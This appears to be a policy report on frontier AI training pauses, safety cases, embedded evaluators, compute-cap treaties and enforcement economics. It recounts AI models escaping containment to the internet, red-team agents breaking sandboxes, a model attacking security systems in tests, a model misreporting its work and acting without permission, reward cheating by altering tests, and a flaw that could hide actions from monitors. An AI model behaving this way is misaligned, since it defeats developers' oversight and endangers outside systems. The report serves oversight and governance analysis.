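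OpenAI had already interrupted the use of one unreleased model, though not its training. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended its employees' access to the model, wrote new tests and added more monitoring before restoring limited access.

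The response to Hugging Face was broader. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access in its research clusters. It soon restored code execution in a safer form, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development at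 the Critical level.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards, as did Astra work that already met the stricter rules. OpenAI gave safety research priority in moving to the more secure systems. It did not announce any halt to pre-training.

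The company decided for itself what had to change before work resumed. It more strictly isolated programs written by its models and added barriers so that one compromised program could not open a path to the internet on its own. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems to investigate.

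OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring picking up suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work:

30 minutes + 30 minutes = 1 hour

An agent could do a lot of damage in an hour. The monitoring is also expensive, adding about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. A developer that spent $50 million running models during training would pay roughly $10 million more to monitor them, and a rival that didn't monitor its models would avoid that expense.

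OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. So OpenAI allows training to continue after a Critical rating, but under stronger protections.

Some of the evidence for releasing Astra came from a test based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a clean record can still hide a small risk. Suppose OpenAI had run 100 tests. A common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of tests:

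Highest plausible rate: 3 / 100 = 3%

Expected failures among 1,000 agents: 3% of 1,000 = 30

Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in real work as it does in a test.

### The September pause

About three weeks after OpenAI restarted the large run, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October.

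During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for shutting down models. It then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This claim is modest, because a capable model might manage to exploit a harder route.

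OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders could not question the decision beforehand. The day before, the nonprofit evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found during a trial review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

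OpenAI separately cancelled the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI cancelled only the release and planned to keep training from the same base model. The original Astra had done well at staying within its instructions, which shows that good results for one version can't replace tests on the next.

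Anthropic paused some training too. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Incidents don't trigger any of the delays promised in its February policy, so the company was using its own judgement.

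### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case. Salvador wanted developers to provide a safety case before release, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties safety cases to deployment, whereas OpenAI would require one while the model is still in training. The company admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

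The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards. The first is alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. The developer would use AI systems and manual checks to look for training tasks that let the model earn a reward by cheating. A coding model might alter the test that checks its work, for example. The developer would penalise such cheating. It would also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and work could not proceed if that rate exceeded a set limit. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its plans from the monitors.

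Containment is meant to keep the model in its test environment even if it tries to leave. The developer would use partly trained versions of the model to attack that environment and every service the model could reach, then repair whatever the attacks broke. It would also keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter.

Monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour as it happens. A live system would alert the person on duty and automatically pause the run before the model did any harm, which would remove the possible one-hour delay in the August procedure.

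These safeguards could form a single argument. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that a model will try to attack an outside company during a run, a 5% chance that an attempt gets past containment, and a 10% chance that the monitors miss an attack that does:

10% × 5% × 10% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000

But the last two figures may not be independent. If any model clever enough to escape could also blind the monitors, the monitors would add nothing:

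10% × 5% = 0.5%, or 1 in 200

The risk would then be ten times higher than the developer believed. This worry is not purely theoretical, because METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of actions. Anyone judging a safety case should therefore check whether one failure could defeat several protections at once.

At OpenAI those judges would be senior managers. thezvi lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and would like to add the board and technical staff. Staff could also imagine in advance how the run might fail and write down their objections. thezvi praises the list but doubts it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced model. thezvi also wants the company to treat an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stop it.

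### How a safety case differs from a licence application

A safety case covers much of what Salvador wanted a training licence application to include, but his plan would require the developer to persuade someone outside the company.

| Question | OpenAI's safety case | Salvador's training authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| When does the developer need it? | Before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Before training starts |
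| What is the main evidence? | Tests of the model's behaviour, containment and monitoring | A forecast of the model's abilities, the planned computation and data, and the security of the site |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's senior managers | Independent experts and senior officials |
| Who can stop the run? | OpenAI | OpenAI or the regulator |

Who gives the approval matters because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, a veto works when its holder is more cautious than the company. At OpenAI, only the head of safety has a job that clearly calls for such caution, and the approval adds little if the other managers can overrule that person.

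Internal review also has advantages, since OpenAI's managers know the model better than an official would and can change their rules within days of discovering a new kind of attack. California could also enforce some of these rules under SB 53. If OpenAI put the safety-case requirement into its published framework and then ignored it, the state could seek a fine, but the company could avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first.

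The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not employees' or customers' use of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. It also says that the company now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not guarantee that anyone beyond the managers in charge will look at a particular run.

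### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies also signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, unlike the audits in the FRONTIER Act, and according to the Associated Press it amounts to companies policing themselves.

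Anthropic announced its first agreement in October. METR's staff will get hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic's employees are supposed to share information with them, except on subjects such as model design, which the company thinks is too likely to leak.

OpenAI had let METR and Redwood try a similar arrangement, but METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings it could publish. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and fear that OpenAI will use the case to close off outside oversight. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI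 defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
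- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than the one it had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms give the evaluators some independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

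OpenAI says these agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible. But the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so they might not find out if managers approved a run on weak evidence. All three dismissed researchers consider the agreements a retreat from the pledge.

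### Do developers stop in time?

The events of 2026 give some support to the view that developers will stop when they see a danger. OpenAI gave up weeks of its most advanced training and paid for better monitoring, though no official had ordered it to. It restricted work on Astra because of what the model could do, before Astra had harmed anyone, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. A company that cared only about speed would have released the model and promised to fix it later.

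But both of the broad training pauses followed an escape. Before July, OpenAI ran models with tools in research systems that it did not fully monitor and could not keep isolated, and it stopped to fix these problems only after agents had attacked another company. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement named the incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argues that fixing problems as they appear won't work once AI systems act on their own. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants AI companies to adopt backup systems like those at nuclear plants and busy airports, and doesn't think new laws alone would be enough.

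The September escape is the strongest evidence against letting a company approve its own restart. OpenAI had set the conditions for restarting in August, decided that it had met them and resumed the large run. Within weeks, a model was on the internet again. METR and Redwood found weaknesses even in a trial review, which suggests that outside inspectors would catch some of what a company overlooks, though they might also have missed the configuration error behind this escape.

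OpenAI's pauses were also short, at two weeks and 11 days. They set the company back somewhat, but they don't show that a developer would stop for a year while its rivals continued. Anthropic considered that situation in advance and withdrew its promise to stop. Florida's attorney general has now asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties have approved its safeguards, according to thezvi. OpenAI replied that it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry.

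*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's proposal for a series of capability limits. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to pass a check showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI has not proposed an exact threshold for the first limit or explained how a developer would pass the check.

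## Treaty drafts that cap training, and how a hidden run would be found

Neither OpenAI's rules nor an American law such as the Sanders–Casar bill would bind developers in China. A treaty could, if each government had a way to check that the others were complying.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles with a commentary on each. They fear that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity and want to halt progress towards one until researchers know how to build it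 safely, which might take decades.

The United States and China would run the treaty together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An Executive Council, with these two countries as its first members, would set policy by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

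### The limits on training

The draft sets its limits by the amount of computation, and it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, even if the model is older than the treaty.

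The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so its developer could not legally repeat the run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit. People could keep using these models, and the treaty could hardly prevent it, because anyone can download the weights of many of them.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. Earlier treaties have also set limits below what countries already had. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

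A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to show the technical body all its training code and data, and estimate the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site, and the run could not start until both had agreed in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

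This is a full training approval requirement, and it is stricter than Salvador's because two rival governments would each hold a veto. A Chinese or American inspector could block a medium-sized run at a French university for reasons unrelated to safety. The technical body could make exceptions, even above the 10^24 limit, for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, but either government could veto those too.

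### Control of chips and research

Limits on computation are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

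The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. An H100 working at a realistic but optimistic rate performs about 10^15 operations per second:

Speed of 16 chips: 16 × 10^15 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Time to reach 10^22 FLOP: 10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days

Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: 100 times as long, or about 2 years

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore exceed the lower threshold in a week, but would need two years to reach the level of a banned run.

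Members would update their registers of chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic inside declared data centres would help show whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. If inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

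The draft also restricts research, because better methods could produce a dangerous model without a larger run. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, allows training outside monitored facilities, or improves AI chips. The technical body would decide which work to monitor and which to prohibit, and members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular use, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

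Governments would enforce this partly by monitoring people. They could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in certain organisations. Monitoring the technical staff of the top AI companies seems manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that there are around 5,000 of them. The wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the main AI conferences by their estimate.

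They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. The courts have not settled whether that rule is constitutional. The government sued *The Progressive* in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Safe AI research would be harder to separate from dangerous research, since a more efficient way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general-purpose one.

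### Inspections and the response to a breach

Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site in another country. If the council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, and both the host and the country that asked would have to approve the inspectors.

The council decides by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to break the treaty, could each block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this serious gap by letting both run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. But a satellite image may raise a suspicion that only an inspection can settle.

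A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. It could act against members and non-members, on credible evidence and without the council's prior approval. It would have to explain the action publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the council would review it.

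Members would promise not to retaliate, but countries outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise. A government that attacked an ordinary data centre, mistaking it for a secret superintelligence project, could start a war. Scher and colleagues cite past attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, including the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, but admit that precedents show only that governments can take such action, not that it will work.

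A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or permanently disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb. The rule also depends on a government that has decided to leave cooperating in its own disarmament.

### Chips in return for approval rules

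Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes supervising frontier training rather than stopping it. Each country would first require developers to notify it of large runs, then require risk assessments, and might eventually require official approval before training. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write common standards and check that countries followed them. It would also promote useful AI and help share the benefits.

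The countries that supply advanced chips would then sign a Secure Chips Agreement. They would stop selling large quantities of the best chips to any country whose rules the agency had not certified.

A country that wants a frontier AI industry but makes no advanced chips has a reason to adopt the approval rules, because its developers can then keep buying chips. If it refuses to regulate, they have only the chips they already own, which soon fall behind those of their rivals. The country will need more chips in a year or two, so it also has a reason to keep enforcing the rules after it has been certified, much as a drug company has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

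Countries that already regulate AI have another reason to join, because their developers could lose business to a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with weak rules. Cutting off the supply of chips to such a country would protect the regulating countries' safety and their AI industries.

The plan needs only a few supplier countries to agree. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and notes that many of the steps in making the chips are each done by only one to three companies. By comparison, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear suppliers control.

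But withholding chips also gives countries a reason to smuggle them or build their own. Belfield accepts this, and expects some importers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent a system that lets only some countries have the best chips. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. That would make it easier to set up than MIRI's treaty, but it would leave out the main rival. The threat of losing chips would also do little to restrain the United States, which leads the countries making the threat.

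### What could reveal a hidden run

A large training run needs chips, electricity, a building and staff, and investigators can look for all of them. Scher and colleagues rated how useful different methods would be for finding clusters of different sizes in another country. The table gives the smallest cluster for which they called each method very useful, and the largest run that such a cluster could complete in about four months, or 10^7 seconds. For 10,000 chips, the calculation is:

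10^4 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^7 seconds = 10^26 FLOP

| Method | Smallest cluster, in H100s | Largest run in four months | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | In use |
| Power use | 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | Usable now for large sites |
| Chip sales records | 16 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Records exist but have gaps |
| Compulsory reports by owners and cloud companies | 16 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Needs legislation |
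| Inspections | 100 | 10^24 FLOP | Established for nuclear sites, needs a treaty for AI |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Could start soon, results uncertain |

The ratings, which are expert judgements rather than trial results, suggest that governments could already find many of the sites able to complete a 10^26 run. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would be harder to enforce, because 100 chips could reach it in four months and a cluster that small would not show up in satellite images or power use. Investigators would have to rely on records, reports, inspections and whistleblowers.

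Chip records give a rough idea of how much computing power could be missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which leaves about a million. If each matched an H100 and someone had gathered them all in one place, they could complete a 10^26 run in little more than a day:

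10^26 / (10^6 × 10^15) = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

This figure is an upper bound, since nobody thinks all the missing chips are in one building. Still, chip records alone can't rule out a secret run.

Buildings and electricity are harder to overlook at the largest scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would need about 13. It also cites an estimate that about 500 data centres around the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. High power use can therefore tell investigators where to look, but not whether a site is training a model or storing holiday photographs. The signal is also getting weaker, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After two years, the same computing power would need:

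130 / 1.6^2 ≈ 51 megawatts

People outside government can also watch construction. A satellite analyst interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that people could track the largest data centres being built through commercial images and announcements of chip purchases. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* warns that nobody can completely rule out a hidden site with 100,000 H100s, although it would be hard to conceal.

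A cloud company knows which developers rent its chips and how much computing power each has bought. Belfield proposes that auditors receive regular, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres are used. A law could require such reports for runs of any size, but their accuracy would depend on the company's honesty, so officials would need to check them against chip sales and power use.

An inspector who gets inside a data centre can recognise it immediately from its server racks and cooling equipment. Nuclear inspection shows that such a system can work on a large scale. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared sites and uses over 1,400 cameras. But the system took a long time to build, and according to Belfield, the agency's model inspection agreement came 13 years after its founding.

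Whistleblowers can reveal a run of any size, including one in a military facility that foreign inspectors can't enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the use of human sources as highly feasible within a year. MIRI's draft would cancel any contract that stopped employees from reporting a breach, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. But small projects have fewer people who might speak out, and a government can choose staff for their loyalty.

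### Checking a known data centre

Finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways governments could check this when a project uses thousands of chips for several months. Three use hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

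Governments could start using the human methods with little preparation. The hardware would give more detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined country could get around it until engineers have done much more research and testing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing secure enough chip features would take two to five years, and they had seen no significant progress by late 2025. Until then, a treaty would need inspectors permanently on site, which raises the risk that they will take commercial or military secrets home.

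### Why a fixed threshold weakens

If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor g each year, a developer can match a 10^26 FLOP model after t years with:

10^26 / g^t

Scher and colleagues use a historical figure of 3 for g. After two years, this gives:

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the original model was dangerous, the new one is too, yet it falls far below a 10^26 threshold. The halving every eight months that Salvador cites works out at almost the same rate, about 2.8 a year. But past averages may not hold, and the answer is very sensitive to g:

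| Yearly factor g | Computation needed after two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar invention could shorten a threshold's useful life by about two years, with little warning.

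Detection gets harder at the same rate. At g = 3, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 1,100 in two years, and satellites are much less reliable at finding a cluster of that size.

The technical body in MIRI's draft treaty could lower the thresholds, and in an emergency its director-general could lower them immediately for 30 days. But each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under supervision. Eventually the limit would reach ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and don't think anyone should. This problem is their main argument for restricting research, since a treaty that slowed the discovery of better methods would bring g closer to 1. Belfield instead expects thresholds to rise so that they cover only the few largest systems. That would keep the burden small, but older frontier models would no longer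 be supervised, whether or not they are safe.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that pre-training may be giving way to other sources of ability, especially "reasoning" models, of which o1 was an early example. When he wrote in January 2025, several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs. One possible cause was a shortage of good text, though Caputo notes that researchers disagreed about this. If he is right, a threshold based on pre-training will become even less reliable, and more companies will be able to build frontier models.

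MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning and other later training. It doesn't count the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, so someone could get better results from a legal model by letting it work longer. The technical body would watch for such improvements, but the training limits could not prevent them. Caputo would have regulators track data, new methods and the computation used to run models, as well as training. Chip records would still help, because running a reasoning model for many users also takes many chips.

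### Would rivals cheat?

The most common objection to a treaty is that China or the United States would sign and then train in secret. Supporters reply that a country that cheated would need a secret supply of chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A country would struggle to copy this supply chain, especially in secret.

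This reply is good for chips that don't exist yet, but much weaker for those already in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. By the calculation above, 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 run in less than two weeks. China's own chip industry is also growing. Governments will have to find more chips the longer they wait to start counting.

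Controlling the chip supply also works slowly. A country that breaks the treaty can keep using its existing chips for several years, and better methods let it do more with them. The threat of losing future chips may deter a government that expects a long competition, but it would do little to deter one that believed a single training run would give it a superintelligence and a permanent lead.

A treaty can be useful without catching every violation, because governments and developers will weigh the chance of getting caught. But MIRI's draft has less room for error than most arms treaties. If one country secretly builds a few extra missiles, the others can still defend themselves, whereas Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

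### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Trump and Xi, with another exchange due by November.

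These steps resemble the early stages of a path that Scher and colleagues suggest. The two countries would first set up secure lines of communication, then warn each other before major training runs. Binding limits and inspections would come later. A channel for incidents could help after an accident like the one at Hugging Face, but it doesn't oblige either country to disclose a training run or ask permission for one. Given his speech to the United Nations, Trump would probably be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors approve American runs.

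## How each condition changes what a developer does

A developer tempted to break a training rule has to weigh what it would gain against the chance of getting caught, much like a government tempted to break a treaty. A simple formula makes it possible to compare the laws and proposals, although it treats developers as if they cared only about money.

### When obeying costs less than cheating

A developer has a financial reason to comply when:

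c + v × d < p × (F + L)

The left side is the cost of obeying, where c is what the developer spends to meet the conditions, v is the value it loses per day of delay, and d is the number of days. On the right side, p is the chance that the authority detects a breach, F is the fine, and L is the value of the licence the developer would lose.

In a hypothetical example, meeting the conditions costs $200 million, each day of delay costs $50 million, approval takes 30 days, and a developer that skips approval has a 50% chance of getting caught.

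Cost of obeying: $200 million + 30 × $50 million = $1.7 billion

Expected penalty, $100 million fine only: 50% × $100 million = $50 million

Expected penalty, same fine plus loss of a $40 billion licence: 50% × $40.1 billion = $20.05 billion

The fine alone is far too small to deter the developer. It would have to exceed $3.4 billion. If the developer could lose its licence, it should comply even if it thinks it has only a 5% chance of getting caught, because its expected loss would be 5% of $40.1 billion, or about $2 billion.

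This assumes that officials who catch a breach always revoke the licence. They may hesitate, as drug regulators have when companies were late with promised trials. Suppose the developer expects officials to revoke the licence in only one case out of 20:

50% × ($100 million + 5% × $40 billion) = $1.05 billion

Cheating now costs the developer less than obeying. With these figures, the threat deters cheating only if the developer believes there is at least an 8% chance that officials would carry it out.

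Officials may be even more hesitant to revoke a licence when it is more valuable. Investors have valued Anthropic at $1 trillion or more ahead of its stock market listing. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that once pension and index funds hold the shares, a huge group of investors will fight any proposal to slow AI development. Officials would find it much easier to suspend a company for a few weeks than to destroy it, so a short suspension may be the better deterrent.

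The formula also leaves out penalties on individual executives. A company can pay an executive's fine, but the executive would have to serve the 20-year prison sentence in the Sanders–Casar bill personally. The formula also doesn't account for some developers acting cautiously without any penalty, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August and September.

### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's accounts show how small most of the proposed fines are. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026:

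$16.96 billion / 92 days ≈ $184 million a day

Fines under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill start at $1 million a day, or about half of 1% of Anthropic's daily revenue. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order is about 5%. The highest daily fine is in the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that would make large AI companies keep a way to shut down their systems. It would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day, or about 11%, for defying an emergency order.

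A fine based on revenue should keep up with a company's growth, but Anthropic has grown too fast even for that. The EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026):

3% × $4.6 billion = $138 million

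That is about 18 hours of sales at the company's latest rate. The cap should rise above $1 billion in 2027, when 2026 becomes the base year.

Fines look larger when compared with profits. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A fine of $20 million a day would total $1.84 billion over a quarter, enough to turn the second quarter's profit into a loss, while a fine of $1 million a day would total $92 million, which a company of this size could treat as a business expense.

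A 60-day suspension of all sales would cost Anthropic about $11 billion in revenue at its latest rate. If the company thought it had a 50% chance of getting caught and suspended, it would expect to lose $5.5 billion, more than three times the cost of obeying in the invented example.

### What a month of delay costs

The $50 million a day in the example is invented, but a new model's first months are valuable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. If a model sells best in its first six months and its successor still arrives on schedule, a 30-day wait removes about a sixth of the model's best-selling period.

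Because its older model stays on sale, the developer would lose only the extra money the new model would have earned and any customers who left for a rival's newer product, not a sixth of its revenue. A developer with a strong existing model therefore loses less by waiting than one whose current model has fallen behind, so the second developer has more reason to cheat.

### Chips that developers must pay for anyway

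Long-term contracts for computing power give developers another reason to resist a pause. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*:

$70 billion / 365 days ≈ $192 million a day

Much of this spending is fixed. An earlier version of Anthropic's filing gave a total of $518 billion, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of it either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference.

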